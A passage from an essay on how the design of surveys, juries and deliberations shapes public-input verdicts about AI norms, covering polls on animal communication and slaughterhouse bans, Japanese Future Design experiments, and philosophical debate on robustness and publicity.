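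The 60% figure, from the Earth Species Project's *What the World Thinks About AI and Animal Communication*, combines people who wanted animals to vote directly on issues that affect them, to have an advisory role, or to have human representatives. These are very different proposals, and someone who wants a biologist to advise a parliament on behalf of whales may still reject the idea of whales voting.

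The answers in the table don't contradict one another. A person can want human representatives for animals and still think that better relationships would protect animals more. But an organisation could cite the 60% to claim that "the public wants animals to have a say", and a critic could dispute this by citing the 25% who chose shared decisions when they had to pick one approach.

The choice of which answers to add together also affects other results. Asked who should own a recording of an animal's communication, 39.7% chose the community protecting the animals, 32.8% the human who recorded it, and 17.3% the animals themselves. The Collective Intelligence Project adds the figures for the community and the animals and reports that 57% favour the animal or its protectors. Adding the figures for the community and the recorder instead would show that 72.5% want humans to own it. Similarly,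 the Collective Intelligence Project reports on its *Global Dialogues* page that over 90% believe that animals have languages, cultures and emotions, but the Earth Species Project gives 94% for emotions, 91% for language and only 63% for culture.

Comparisons between countries are weaker evidence than the overall results. The Collective Intelligence Project highlights a comment that humans can barely tolerate a different skin colour, let alone a different species. Agreement with it was 94% in Pakistan and 16% in Canada. But the survey averaged only 16 participants per country, so some national figures may rest on very few people.

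The Earth Species Project builds this technology, so it has an interest in how the public sees it. Its *Our 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the survey as a baseline on public sentiment, under the heading "Preparing Society for Impact". In its post on the results, the organisation also claims "a clear mandate from the global public" to build the technology with humility and deploy it with care. In the survey result closest to that claim, 45.2% of participants called AI for understanding other species a good use of technology, 11 times the share who rejected it. About half did neither, so the result shows a favourable balance of opinion but not a clear mandate.

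The partner's interest is a good reason to test whether other reasonable questions would have produced the same results. It does not make the results wrong, and participants also asked for restrictions, some of which would apply to people who use the Earth Species Project's models.

### Versions that would test the survey

The result on rules refers to companies "profiting from animals", which may bring to mind factory farms and circuses. To test the effect of this phrase, the organisers could show a random half of participants a neutral description, such as "companies that farm, exhibit or sell animals". They could also tell half that strict rules might delay tools for conservation. Neither change alters the proposed norm, so a difference in responses between the halves would count as sensitivity to the design.

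The reference to companies also leaves out non-profit developers such as the Earth Species Project. Asking about every organisation that uses AI to understand animals would be a different question, because someone could want strict rules for meat producers but not for researchers. It would still be useful to ask, since readers might otherwise assume that the 84.9% also wanted rules for non-profit developers.

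On democracy, the organisers could ask participants about direct votes, advisory roles and human representatives separately, with "no formal role" as an equally prominent answer. They could also replace "nature's voices" with "data about wildlife and the environment" for half of the sample. Planners already use data on river pollution, and people who approve of this may not believe that a river has a voice.

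The question about an ecocentric society combines several ideas. A participant who wants to protect wildlife may call such a society "somewhat appealing" without wanting AI systems to govern. Hobbhahn and colleagues found much lower agreement when AI systems replaced humans as decision-makers. A version of the question in which elected governments use the same data would show how much of the appeal depends on AI.

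The organisers could also tell a random half of participants that one of the survey's sponsors builds the technology. If support were lower in that half, readers would know that it depended partly on participants not thinking about the sponsor.

### Support for banning slaughterhouses

Researchers have tried several wordings of another question about animals, whether to ban slaughterhouses. Anthis (2017) reported the first results in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey 2017*, a survey of 1,094 American adults by the Sentience Institute, a research group that advises animal advocates. Participants read the statement "I support a ban on slaughterhouses" and chose one of six levels of agreement or disagreement, or "No opinion".

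Among participants with an opinion, 47.4% agreed with a ban, which was about 43% of all participants. This was more support than the institute had expected, since it had published a prediction of 15% to 42%. Yet 97.5% of those with an opinion also agreed that eating animals or being vegetarian is a personal choice, and that nobody has the right to tell them which to choose. Later surveys found similar support for a ban, from roughly 39% to 43% of all participants. Some advocates took this as a reason to make bolder demands.

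Norwood and Murray (2018), who ran one of the later surveys, suspected that some people did not know what a slaughterhouse was. They asked supporters of the ban whether they had known that without slaughterhouses they would not be able to eat meat. About 27% had not, and removing them from the supporters reduced support from 47% to 34%. But that calculation still counts them as respondents who did not support the ban. Excluding them from the total as well gives about 39%, and some of them might still have supported the ban after learning what it meant.

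For *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming*, the think tank Rethink Priorities told 700 Americans in July 2022 that some members of Congress were proposing to make slaughterhouses illegal. It explained what slaughterhouses are and said that supporters of the ban believe killing animals is wrong and no way of killing them for meat is humane. It also said that opponents believe people have a right to eat meat, and that current practices are humane and provide good meat at an affordable price. A randomly chosen half of the participants also had to explain their answer.

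Support was 20.4% (95% interval 11.0% to 34.7%) without the request for an explanation and 7.9% (4.3% to 14.0%) with it. Both estimates are imprecise. A second survey, of 2,698 people that August and September, used only the version that requested an explanation, and support was 15.7% (13.0% to 18.8%).

The difference between 20.4% and 7.9% depends partly on weighting. Rethink Priorities weighted the answers to make the sample better match the population, which gave some participants much more influence than others. Although 350 people took part, the interval around 20.4% is about as wide as it would be for a simple random sample of 45. Without the weights, support was 16.5% and 11.5%, a difference of 5 points with an interval from about 0 to 10. Asking for an explanation may therefore have lowered support a lot or hardly at all.

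The second survey adds to this doubt, because the same version received about twice as much support as in the first. Rethink Priorities suggests that the second survey's many questions about rat poison may have put participants in a more pro-animal frame of mind. If so, the surrounding questions could affect support as much as the request to explain does.

### Question order and a promise to stop eating meat

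The order of questions could also have raised support in 2017, because participants had already considered whether farmed animals feel pain and whether the food industry's use of animals made them uncomfortable. Britton and Norwood (2022) suggested in *Can Identity Theory Improve Survey Design?* that some questions bring out a person's ideal self, who lives up to their values, while others bring out the everyday self, who often doesn't. On this account, someone who has just expressed concern for animals may oppose slaughterhouses to avoid looking like a hypocrite.

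Their model gives each self a weight in every answer and penalises sudden changes in those weights. With only two selves, it reduces to

$$w = \bar w - \frac{d}{4\beta},$$

where $w$ is the weight of the ideal self in the current answer, $\bar w$ is its weight in earlier answers, $d$ is how strongly the current question favours the everyday self over the ideal self, and $\beta$ is how much the person minds being inconsistent. The weight cannot go below 0 or above 1. If $\beta$ is large, $w$ stays close to $\bar w$, so the earlier questions still influence the answer. In their experiment, Britton and Norwood found only small effects of this kind. A habit of giving similar answers to successive questions had a larger effect, but it was also small. Question order is therefore unlikely to explain much of the support for a ban.

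They also changed the statement. About half of their participants saw the original wording, while others saw "I support a ban on slaughterhouses and will stop eating meat." Neil Dullaghan, who wrote the Rethink Priorities report, later made an informal tally of 1,528 responses from their 2019 data. He counted 26.5% agreement with the original statement and 18.2% with the longer one, but Norwood could not confirm the figures. If the figures are right, the 8-point gap has an interval of about 4 to 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

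The table compares the surveys by two counting rules. The second column leaves out people who said "no opinion" or "don't know":

| Version | Support among all participants | Support among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Original statement, 2017 | 43% | 47% |
| Original statement, 2019 (informal tally) | 26% | 42% |
| "…and will stop eating meat", 2019 (informal tally) | 18% | 24% |
| Arguments on both sides, July 2022 | 20% | 25% |
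| Arguments and an explanation, July 2022 | 8% | 9% |
| Arguments and an explanation, August–September 2022 | 16% | 19% |

Most of the large apparent drop in support for the original statement between 2017 and 2019 comes from a rise in people with no opinion, from about 11% to 37%. Among those with an opinion, support fell by only about 5 points. Support in the 2022 surveys is low whether or not people with no opinion are counted, so they do not explain that result.

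No version reached 50% by either rule, so the claim that most Americans want to ban slaughterhouses fails in every row. The wording does matter for the weaker claim that support is broad enough to justify bold campaigns, because an advocate could believe that with support at 43% but would struggle to with support at 8%.

### Which differences are due to design

The Sentience Institute replied to Rethink Priorities that every wording influences the answers, and that none is objectively correct or biased. It also pointed out that one question in its own 2021 survey gave arguments both for banning all animal farming, with a transition to plant-based and cultured foods, and for continuing to use animals for food. On a scale from 1 to 6, where higher numbers meant more support for the ban, the average answer was 4.12, above the midpoint of 3.5, so support does not always collapse when people hear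 both sides.

But the two organisations asked about different proposals. Someone could accept an end to animal farming if society moved to cultured meat, yet reject a slaughterhouse ban that mentioned no replacement. We also can't tell from an average of 4.12 what share of people were in favour. The comparison shows that a two-sided question can produce strong support for a ban on animal farming, but it does not show that the low support for a slaughterhouse ban was an artefact.

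The arguments differed as well. Rethink Priorities presented an absolute moral claim in favour of a ban, and against it an appeal to a right, affordable prices and the assurance that current practices are humane. The Sentience Institute's argument for a ban was that it would reduce harm to humans and animals, while its argument against mentioned only the meat that consumers are used to. An organiser could defend either selection, and Rethink Priorities grants that its results may depend on the arguments it chose. Support for the same ban would be sensitive to design if it changed with the arguments presented.

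Any effect of asking for an explanation is more clearly design sensitivity, because the proposal and the arguments stay the same. The effects of weighting the answers or leaving out people with no opinion are also design sensitivity. But if people change their answers after being told what a slaughterhouse does, that change is learning, because someone who doesn't know that a ban would stop the supply of meat cannot give an informed answer.

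Adding "and will stop eating meat" changes the question. Someone may be willing to give up meat if everyone has to, but not alone. Similarly, studies of cage-free eggs have found that many people vote to ban products they buy. The lower agreement with the longer statement therefore does not show that people misunderstood the shorter one.

A November 2022 vote in Sioux Falls, South Dakota, is also hard to compare with the surveys. In that vote, 48% supported a ban on new slaughterhouses within the city. The group behind the proposal objected only to having one nearby, so the result is weak evidence about support for a national ban on behalf of animals.

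The Sentience Institute prefers simple statements partly because they match what readers imagine when they see a survey result. Rethink Priorities prefers arguments on both sides because people would hear them in a real campaign. Both reasons are good, but for different purposes. Neither organisation has compared the wordings by randomly assigning them within one sample. That would take three groups with the same answer options. One group would see only a definition of slaughterhouses and the proposed ban, and the other two would each also see a different pair of arguments.

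### Speaking for future people in the laboratory

Participants may also forget the interests of future people unless someone mentions them. Future Design, a Japanese research programme started by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, tries to prevent this by having some or all participants speak as people from the future while they discuss a present decision. It calls these participants "imaginary future generations".

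Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, tested this with students at Kochi University of Technology. Groups of three, each representing one generation, took turns at a game. The first group chose between option A, which paid 3,600 yen, and option B, which paid 2,700 yen, and then divided the money among its members. Choosing A reduced both options by 900 yen for the next group, while choosing B left them unchanged. Five groups in a row that chose A would earn 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total, while five that chose B would earn 13,500.

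In some groups, one member drew a card that made them a spokesperson for later groups. Kamijo and colleagues told this member to negotiate "with an eye towards maximizing the benefits of those that negotiate after your group". The spokesperson still received a share of their own group's money. Of the 35 groups with a spokesperson, 60% chose the sustainable option, B, compared with 28% of the 25 groups without one.

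The p-value for this difference was 0.017, but the calculation treated the groups as independent. Each group belonged to a sequence of five and could see what earlier groups in the sequence had chosen. If the correlation between choices in the same sequence was 0.1, the p-value would rise to about 0.04, and if it was 0.3, to about 0.11. The spokesperson probably had an effect, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

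The answers of individual members show more about how the spokesperson influenced the result:

| Participants | Share favouring B at the end |
|---|---|
| Members of groups without a spokesperson | 28% |
| Other members of groups with a spokesperson | 54% |
| Spokespeople | 70% |

The instruction practically told the spokespeople to support B, so their support is not surprising. It is more surprising that 30% ended up favouring A. The other members had no such instruction, so the rise from 28% to 54% is better evidence that the spokesperson influenced the discussion. Groups with a spokesperson also disagreed more often and talked for longer, averaging nearly six minutes compared with three and a half for the others.

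Without a spokesperson, groups chose B only if all three members were inclined to cooperate or share equally, according to a questionnaire, and even then only some did. The students completed it after the game, so playing may have affected their answers. In groups with a spokesperson, the number of such members made no clear difference. This suggests that the spokesperson did more than encourage people who were already generous.

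Kamijo and colleagues could not tell why the other members changed. These members may have conformed to the spokesperson's view, and they may also have expected later groups to have spokespeople too, which would make those groups less likely to waste their sacrifice. A secret ballot without the spokesperson would show whether the others had changed their minds or only conformed.

### Yahaba and Suita

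Researchers have also used imaginary future generations in local planning. *What do people say when they become "future people"?* (Hiromitsu, Kitakaji and colleagues, 2020) summarises an earlier project in Yahaba, a town in north-eastern Japan. Groups that spoke as present residents concentrated on current conditions and unmet needs, while those that spoke as future residents gave higher priority to problems that take longer to solve, such as global environmental problems.

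Hiromitsu and colleagues held another deliberation there in 2018, with 22 residents, four town officials and four officials from the Ministry of Finance. Four groups discussed the town's plans for an hour as themselves and then for an hour as residents of 2048. For the second discussion, the organisers asked participants to keep their present age, gender and social position and to "imagine what policies you would like the town to work on". Speaking as future residents increased their interest in basic needs that generations share.

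This instruction leaves participants freer than the laboratory one because it doesn't tell them to maximise anyone's benefits. A resident of 2048 could want lower taxes as easily as cleaner air. But everyone spoke as a present-day resident first. By the second hour, they had covered the most obvious local problems, so they might have moved on to broader ones even without changing roles.

In 2019 the city of Suita, near Osaka, used the method to help prepare its environmental plan. *Changes in perception and the effects of personal attributes in decision-making* (Hara, Naya and colleagues, 2023) describes four workshops with 24 residents and four city officials, in six groups. The participants spoke as themselves in the first workshop. In the second, they assessed some of the city's past waste policies, and then imagined that they had travelled to 2050 without ageing. They kept this role until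 the end of the last workshop.

Participants' proposals became more ambitious when they took the role of residents of 2050. One group discussing energy first proposed public education, enjoyable events, subsidies and tax cuts. In the 2050 role, it proposed strict targets for renewable energy and a budget of about 5% for environmental measures. Another group proposed charging for rubbish disposal and spending the money on research. Hara and colleagues attribute the differences to the change of role. Participants also reported thinking less from the perspective of people today and more from that of a future generation, so they had at least tried to follow the instruction.

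However, no comparison group kept a present-day perspective, and other things changed besides the role. Before participants took it on, a researcher explained why thinking as future generations is important. They also watched a presentation about the experiences of people who had done so before. This may have helped them imagine the future, but it may also have shown them what kind of answer the organisers wanted. Participants also had several months and three more workshops to develop their ideas.

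Some proposals depended on guesses about technology. One group described a 2050 in which drones and flying cars transported goods, and recommended that the city start regulating them in 2020. This is a present-day idea of the future, and people alive in 2050 may find it irrelevant.

### Does the role correct an omission or produce the answer?

A group may overlook the interests of future people, and assigning someone to speak for them can correct this. But an organiser who tells that speaker what to support has decided part of the verdict in advance. This may not matter much in Kamijo and colleagues' game, because later groups almost certainly wanted more money. Future people's interests are less clear in an assembly on AI. One speaker might want strict limits on AI to protect them from catastrophe, while another might want rapid development so that they inherit better medicine.

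As the earlier discussion of witnesses explained, leaving out the speaker is not a neutral default. The organisers still have to decide what the speaker's instructions should be, and they can test how much those instructions matter. They could randomly assign groups to one of five versions:

- nobody has a role
- everyone hears a reminder that the decision will affect future people
- one member speaks for future people and decides what they would want
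- one member speaks for future people and has instructions to maximise their benefits
- one member speaks for people alive today

If the reminder has as much effect as a speaker, the group had probably just overlooked future people. If a speaker who decides freely has a larger effect than the reminder, arguing for future people influences the group beyond bringing them to mind. If only the instruction to maximise benefits changes the verdict, the organisers have largely produced the answer. The last version tests whether groups defer to anyone with an official role. To detect a difference as large as the one between 28% and 60%, researchers would need about 34 groups of three per version, or about 510 people in total.

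The same experiment would work for animals, but the organisers would also need to vary who supplies the evidence about them. A speaker for hens has to rely on such evidence much more than a speaker for future people does, because a human speaker can imagine being a future human.

### No testimony from those affected

Even a perfect experiment of this kind could show only that the verdict changes with the speaker's instructions, not which instructions best represent future people. Researchers can ask living people how well they were represented. For example, if one UK jury had heard from a recruiter and another from a rejected job applicant, the organisers could have surveyed other rejected applicants to find out which witness had described their interests better. Animals and future people can't answer such a survey or object to the design, so researchers can't check any design this way.

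Animals' behaviour provides some evidence of what they prefer. If hens consistently avoid one kind of cage, a witness who claims that they like it is probably wrong. But people have to judge on the hens' behalf whether a chatbot should mention their suffering to someone buying eggs, and how much weight their interests should have against a farmer's income, because the hens' behaviour does not reveal either.

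Better translation of animal communication might narrow the gap, but it would introduce new design choices. Developers would decide which sounds to record and how to turn them into human concepts, and the animals could not correct a bad translation. In the Collective Intelligence Project's 2025 survey, 63.4% of people who were optimistic about AI trusted it to interpret animals without distortion, compared with 29.6% of pessimists.

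Researchers cannot yet observe how future people behave. The residents of Suita in 2050 will be able to say whether they wanted rules for flying cars, but by then the plan for 2020 to 2028 will be long out of date. Their preferences will also depend partly on what earlier residents did, because people get used to the city they grow up in.

Researchers can still test how well people predict what a later public will want over shorter periods. They could ask speakers today to predict what residents will want in ten years, and compare the predictions with a survey taken then. If speakers with open instructions predicted better than speakers who had to maximise future benefits, that would be a reason to prefer open instructions. The result would be weaker evidence about people a century away, whose lives may be much harder to imagine.

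For both animals and future people, organisers can also compare several representatives who prepare independently. A vet, a farmer and an animal-welfare charity might agree that a practice causes pain but disagree about whether to ban it. Their agreement would make the claim about pain more credible, but they could all be making the same mistake, and the animals could not correct them.

The lack of testimony also affects how designs change over time. Farmers and people who eat meat can complain if an assembly gives animals too much weight, but if it gives them too little, a human has to notice and complain on their behalf. An organiser who revises the design after each round of complaints may therefore give animals less and less weight, even if every revision seems fair to the people who asked for it.

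## What agreement across designs does and does not show

Some verdicts stay the same when the design changes. No wording of the slaughterhouse question produced a majority for a ban under either counting rule. Moral Machine players favoured humans over pets both when they had to choose and when a slider let them express indifference. According to the argument from robustness, such verdicts deserve more trust, because when designs with different faults produce the same verdict, it probably does not come from any one fault.

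### Independent lies

The population biologist Richard Levins gave this argument its best-known form in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). He explained that every model of a population simplifies nature, so a result may come from a simplification instead of from the biology. He proposed studying the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. He described the truth reached this way as "the intersection of independent lies", and he called a result a "robust theorem" if the different models led to similar results.

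One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an unpredictable environment evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions. His first model had a few distinct habitats, and his second had a continuous range of habitats. Both supported the claim, but he used them to calculate which population would do best without including genetics, which might prevent that population from evolving. He therefore added a third model with a simple genetic system, and it also supported the claim.

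Levins also described two models whose agreement was misleading. Both implied that species able to multiply faster have smaller populations on average. He traced both results to the same feature: a high growth rate also made an overcrowded population crash faster. Nobody had intended this, and it may not be true in nature. In the simpler model, adding predators from outside could reverse the result.

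*Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, by the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), discusses the wider practice of establishing one result by several methods. It begins with Charles Peirce's remark that reasoning should resemble a cable of many slender fibres rather than a chain, which is only as strong as its weakest link.

### The objection and the replies

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober criticized the argument in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). According to Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, they reasoned that if researchers know at least one of their models is true, then anything all the models imply is true. But if researchers know that every model is false, or don't know whether any is true, agreement between the models is no evidence for the result. Levins wanted to use the method on models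 that are all partly false, so on this view their agreement would not support the result. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, thinks Orzack and Sober's real concern was how to ensure that the models are independent, and that neither Levins nor Weisberg properly answered it.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, replied that a model can be partly true. It has a core $C$, which contains the relationships that researchers want to test, and a variable part $V_i$, which contains the simplifications. If the core implies the result $R$ when combined with each variable part, then

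$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or} \dots \text{or } V_n) \Rightarrow R.$$

If the variable parts cover every admissible alternative, the core alone implies $R$. Otherwise, the wider the range they cover, the more confident researchers can be that the core alone implies $R$.

In public input, the core includes everything the designs share, even features the organisers did not notice. Suppose the same facilitator leads four juries with different briefings, and all four accept a norm. Their agreement is evidence that juries led by this facilitator accept the norm whichever briefing they get, but it is much weaker evidence about juries led by someone else.

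Weisberg's reply uses models of predators and prey. In the simplest one, the ratio of the average number of predators to the average number of prey is $rb/m$, where $r$ is the prey's growth rate, $m$ is the predators' death rate and $b$ is the rate at which predators turn captured prey into offspring. A pesticide that kills both species lowers $r$ and raises $m$, so prey become more common relative to predators. This result still holds when the model limits the number of prey or how much a predator can eat, although other features of the simplest model disappear.

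Weisberg concludes that such agreement identifies a conditional claim. If the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey, then a pesticide will help the prey, other things being equal. He thinks confidence in this claim comes from earlier success in describing nature with the same kind of mathematics, not from the agreement between models. To apply the claim to a real lake, a biologist also has to show that the condition holds there and that nothing else interferes.

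Agreement among assemblies supports a conditional claim, for example that most adults would accept a norm if they heard a balanced briefing and discussed it. It does not show that the public accepts the norm now.

In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen reports that McLoone, Orzack and Sober argued in 2025 that existing defences of robustness rely on learning tautologies. A model's implications follow by logic, so someone who already knew them all would learn nothing from another derivation. Lehtinen replies that real researchers do not know them all. This version of the objection does not apply to agreement among human assemblies, because nobody can deduce their verdicts in advance.

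### When agreement is evidence

In *The epistemic value of independent lies*, the philosopher Margherita Harris (2021) imagines someone who gets a reading of 300 pounds on several bathroom scales from different manufacturers. They can trust the reading because they have no reason to think that the scales share a fault. Harris argues that agreement between models is different, because a person's weight causes the readings on the scales, but the truth of a result does not cause a model to imply it. She was criticising *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis*, in which Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni defended robustness in economics as a way of reaching one result by independent means. Dethier, by contrast, holds in *The Unity of Robustness* that the value of agreement depends on the same factors for models as for experiments.

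What people think affects how they vote in a human assembly, so its result is more like a measurement of their views, while a simulated assembly's result is more like a model's prediction of those views. In the simulations of the South Korean reactor poll, all six language models produced a final majority against construction, whereas the real panel had a majority in favour. Agreement among the models therefore did not rule out an error common to all six.

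Agreement between designs is good evidence only if three conditions hold. The first is that the designs differ in the feature that people suspect of producing the verdict. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) discusses Jonah Schupbach's account, in which a new method adds support if it can rule out a rival explanation that earlier methods could not. For example, in 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving about in water, and one proposed explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Watching more pollen would not have tested this explanation. The discovery that inorganic particles moved in the same way ruled it out and supported Einstein's later explanation that water molecules were hitting the grains.

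By the same logic, a third UK jury on explainable AI would have needed to hear different witnesses to test whether the witnesses had produced the verdicts in the stroke and kidney cases. Lehtinen notes that researchers gain almost no confidence by varying only what they already expected to be irrelevant.

The designs must also have independent errors, meaning that if we already knew what the population would really accept, learning that one design gave the wrong verdict would not make an error by another more likely. Separate samples help because an unlucky draw of participants in one process does not affect the next. Re-analysing one set of votes in 144 ways does not help, because every analysis uses the same participants.

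Finally, nobody must have chosen the set of designs because they agree.

### How much shared errors matter

An invented example shows how much the last two conditions matter. Suppose that, before any test, it is equally likely that most people would or would not accept a norm after a fair process. Each design gives the right verdict 80% of the time. If errors are independent and $n$ designs all accept the norm, the probability that most people would accept it is

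$$\frac{0.8^n}{0.8^n + 0.2^n}.$$

This probability is 80% with one design and 98% with three. If the designs always make the same errors, the second and third acceptances add no evidence, and the probability stays at 80%.

Errors can also be partly shared. Suppose there is a probability $s$ that all the designs have a bias that makes them accept the norm whatever people think, and that otherwise their errors are independent. The probability becomes

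$$\frac{s + (1-s)\,0.8^n}{[\,s + (1-s)\,0.8^n\,] + [\,s + (1-s)\,0.2^n\,]}.$$

| Designs, all accepting | Independent errors | 10% chance of a shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 83% |
| 3 | 98% | 84% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 66% |

In the last column, confidence eventually falls as more designs agree. Designs that are wrong a fifth of the time should sometimes disagree. Ten unbiased designs would all accept a popular norm only about 11% of the time, so ten acceptances suggest that something is forcing the result. More accurate designs would reduce this effect but not remove the doubt. Even if unbiased designs never made a mistake, a 10% chance of a shared bias would keep the probability at or below 91%, however many designs agreed. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* similarly argues that high confidence in a result from several models requires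 showing that it does not depend on any false assumption the models share.

Choosing which designs to report after seeing their results also weakens the evidence. If most people would reject the norm, the chance that three designs with independent errors all result in acceptance is only 0.8%. But an organiser who runs ten such designs has a 32% chance of getting at least three acceptances. If the organiser publishes only those three, a reader who knew about this practice should put the probability that most people would accept the norm at about 76%, instead of 98%.

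### A bias common to all participants

Every public-input process samples living humans. Suppose a survey, several juries and an online vote all lead to the conclusion that a chatbot should put human interests before those of animals when the two conflict. If the designs meet the three conditions, a loaded word or a persuasive witness is unlikely to explain the agreement. But participants may all have favoured humans because they are human themselves, and no combination of these designs can rule that out.

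Whether this is an error depends on what the company claims. If it claims only that people want the chatbot to put humans first, the agreement is good evidence, because a preference for their own species is part of what people want. If it claims that the norm is fair to animals, that preference may have biased the results of every design in the same direction. Similarly, if ten polls of landlords all found support for higher rents, they would be strong evidence of what landlords want but hardly any evidence that rents should rise.

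A pollster who suspects landlords of bias can ask tenants, but nobody can ask animals or future people, so testing for bias against those groups requires a different kind of evidence. Organisers could compare participants who have more to lose from a norm with those who have less. If people who eat meat every day give animals less weight than people who rarely eat it, self-interest may be part of the reason. But some people rarely eat meat because they already care about animals, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of self-interest from the effect of existing beliefs.

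An experiment can better test how self-interest among people alive today affects their concern for future people. In the Japanese game about successive generations, choosing the sustainable option cost each group 900 yen. Researchers could randomly vary this cost and measure how far participants' concern for later groups falls as it rises. The experiment would still not include anyone from the future. Even if participants were asked to speak as residents of 2050, the money or taxes at stake would still belong to people alive today.

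The verdict could be biased and still be right, because human interests might deserve priority for reasons that have nothing to do with who voted. Those reasons have to be judged as arguments, since another vote among humans could be biased in the same way.

### Norms that nobody mentions

A norm can also be missing from every result because nobody thought of it. Suppose that 70% of participants would vote for a norm about animals, but only one in 200 would propose one without prompting, and no seed statement or briefing mentions animals. In a conversation of 50 people, there is about a 78% chance that nobody proposes such a norm. The chance that nobody proposes one in any of four separate conversations is about 37%. An organiser who compared the four lists could then accurately report that the absence of such a norm was robust, even though most participants would have voted for it.

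If a norm is absent from the results because nobody voted on it, participants did not reject it. Organisers can make this clear by listing rejected norms separately from those that participants never considered. Larger conversations also help, because someone among 1,000 people would almost certainly propose the norm. Even then, a moderator might remove it or too few people might see it.

A detailed briefing can make the omission worse. In Levins's example, a modeler can reasonably say that plants need nutrients, but listing only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen does not matter. Participants asked how a chatbot should treat "everyone it affects" are free to think of animals, but if the briefing lists users, workers and children, they may assume the list is complete.

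Organisers can test whether participants reject a norm about animals or merely overlook it by adding one seed statement about animals to a randomly chosen half of the conversations. If participants accept the norm in those conversations and it is missing from the rest, it was absent earlier because no seed statement prompted it. Its absence would then be a fragile result, and Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen (2023) observe that finding a result to be fragile can be as valuable as finding it robust, or more so. But the test works only for omissions that someone already suspects.

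### Choosing the set of designs

Even when several designs are compared, an organiser may be able to steer the result by choosing which ones to include. Weisberg wants a set diverse enough that the result does not depend on an arbitrary selection, but someone has to judge whether it is diverse enough. Harris similarly asks which class of models an agreement is supposed to be about. If a committee chooses the designs, a critic can ask who chose the committee, or who chose the rule for selecting it.

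The regress matters most for verdicts that often change with the design, because the organiser has more power to influence the result by choosing which designs to test. Suppose there are 40 reasonable designs and the organiser will test eight. If a norm would pass under 39 of them, no selection can make it look unpopular. If it would pass under only 12, an organiser who could predict the results could pick eight designs under which it passes or eight under which it fails.

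Organisers can limit the selective choice of designs by registering the set in advance. They publish every design, the counting rule and the date of each process before anyone takes part, and then report all the results. This stops them from running ten designs and publishing three, but they could still register eight designs that they expect to agree, and pilots or simulated assemblies can help them guess which ones will. They also need a rule for designs that fail for practical reasons, such as a witness falling ill. Otherwise, they could use these failures as an excuse to drop unwelcome results.

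Organisers can also let critics nominate designs. Critics often have a rival explanation in mind, so they are likely to propose the comparison that would test it. Some critics of the South Australian nuclear jury might have nominated a jury without the three extra witnesses, and others a jury of 40 people instead of several hundred. Nomination therefore helps meet the first condition, that designs differ in the suspected feature. But someone still has to decide who may nominate and which proposals are reasonable, because a critic could propose a one-sided briefing just to produce a disagreement. A well-funded industry could also submit far more designs than a small charity. Animals and future people cannot nominate anything, so a design that tests the effect of leaving them out will be included only if someone else proposes it.

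The third method is to draw designs at random from an agreed list. If a norm would pass under 12 of 40 designs, it would pass under a majority of eight randomly drawn designs only about 4% of the time. The organiser no longer controls the draw, but whoever writes the list can still influence the result. Adding 20 near-copies of designs under which the norm passes would raise that chance to about 43%. The parties therefore have to agree on what counts as a separate design and on whether participants answer the same question in every design, just as analysts have to decide which options are equivalent in a multiverse analysis.

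A random draw can also miss the design that matters most. If only two of the 40 designs include a witness for animals, a draw of eight will miss both about 64% of the time. Sorting the list into kinds and drawing from each prevents this, but only if someone has already recognised that a witness for animals makes a design a different kind.

The three methods work better together. Critics could add to the list, the organisers could publish it with the sorting and the rule for the draw, and an outside body could make the draw. An organiser who wanted a particular verdict would then have to influence the list before the draw, while critics could still object. Someone would still decide who counts as a critic and when the list is complete. If nobody involved thinks of future people, every design may leave them out, and agreement between the designs will not reveal the omission.

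## Whether reporting sensitivity answers the steering objection

When an organiser tests a verdict under several designs and publishes every result, a company that relies on the verdict can say it has hidden nothing. Its critics can reply that the published results prove their case by showing how much the choice of design mattered.

If the verdict held under every design tested, the company has the better argument. The steering objection assumes that another reasonable design would have changed the verdict, and the figures are evidence against that. They aren't conclusive, since all the designs may share a fault, but critics who can read the list of designs can point out what is missing.

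If the verdict changed when the design of the deliberation changed, a company that publishes this concedes the critics' premise that the verdict depends on the design. But the verdict would have the same weakness if the company kept quiet, and the company would also be misleading people about it. Publication therefore answers a charge of deception, but not the critics' main charge, which is that the verdict lacks public authority.

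### Publicity as a test of legitimacy

Philosophers have long used publicity, meaning openness, to test whether a use of power is legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Immanuel Kant held in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it is incompatible with publicity. If a company's principle were to use whichever briefing produces the verdict it wants and present that verdict as the public's own, announcing the principle would defeat it, because nobody would believe the verdict was the public's. A company that reports its results under each of several designs doesn't have this problem.

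But passing Kant's test does not make an action right. Kant thought that a ruler with irresistible power could openly threaten rebels with death, because the announcement would not weaken the ruler's position. By this reasoning, the stronger a despot is, the more principles pass the test. A company whose chatbot people need for their work could likewise lose nothing by announcing that it will choose the briefing alone and that users must accept the result. Users would still have no say.

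Harmless secrets can also fail the test. A police raid on the mafia would not work if the police announced the date, but that does not make the raid unjust. Organisers similarly have good reason to stop two juries from comparing briefings before they vote. They can announce in advance that the briefings will differ and publish them after the vote.

The political philosopher John Rawls set a more demanding standard for public rules. People must be able to know what a rule requires, know that others know it too, and tell how far others comply with it. Rawls meant this standard for principles of justice for a whole society, but it is also useful for a company's procedure. Anyone with the vote totals can check whether a company keeps a promise to adopt any norm that more than half of participants support under each of four named designs, but nobody can check a promise to adopt norms that have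 "broad support after a fair process". Sensitivity figures alone don't meet the standard, because they show how the result varied but not what the company had to do about it.

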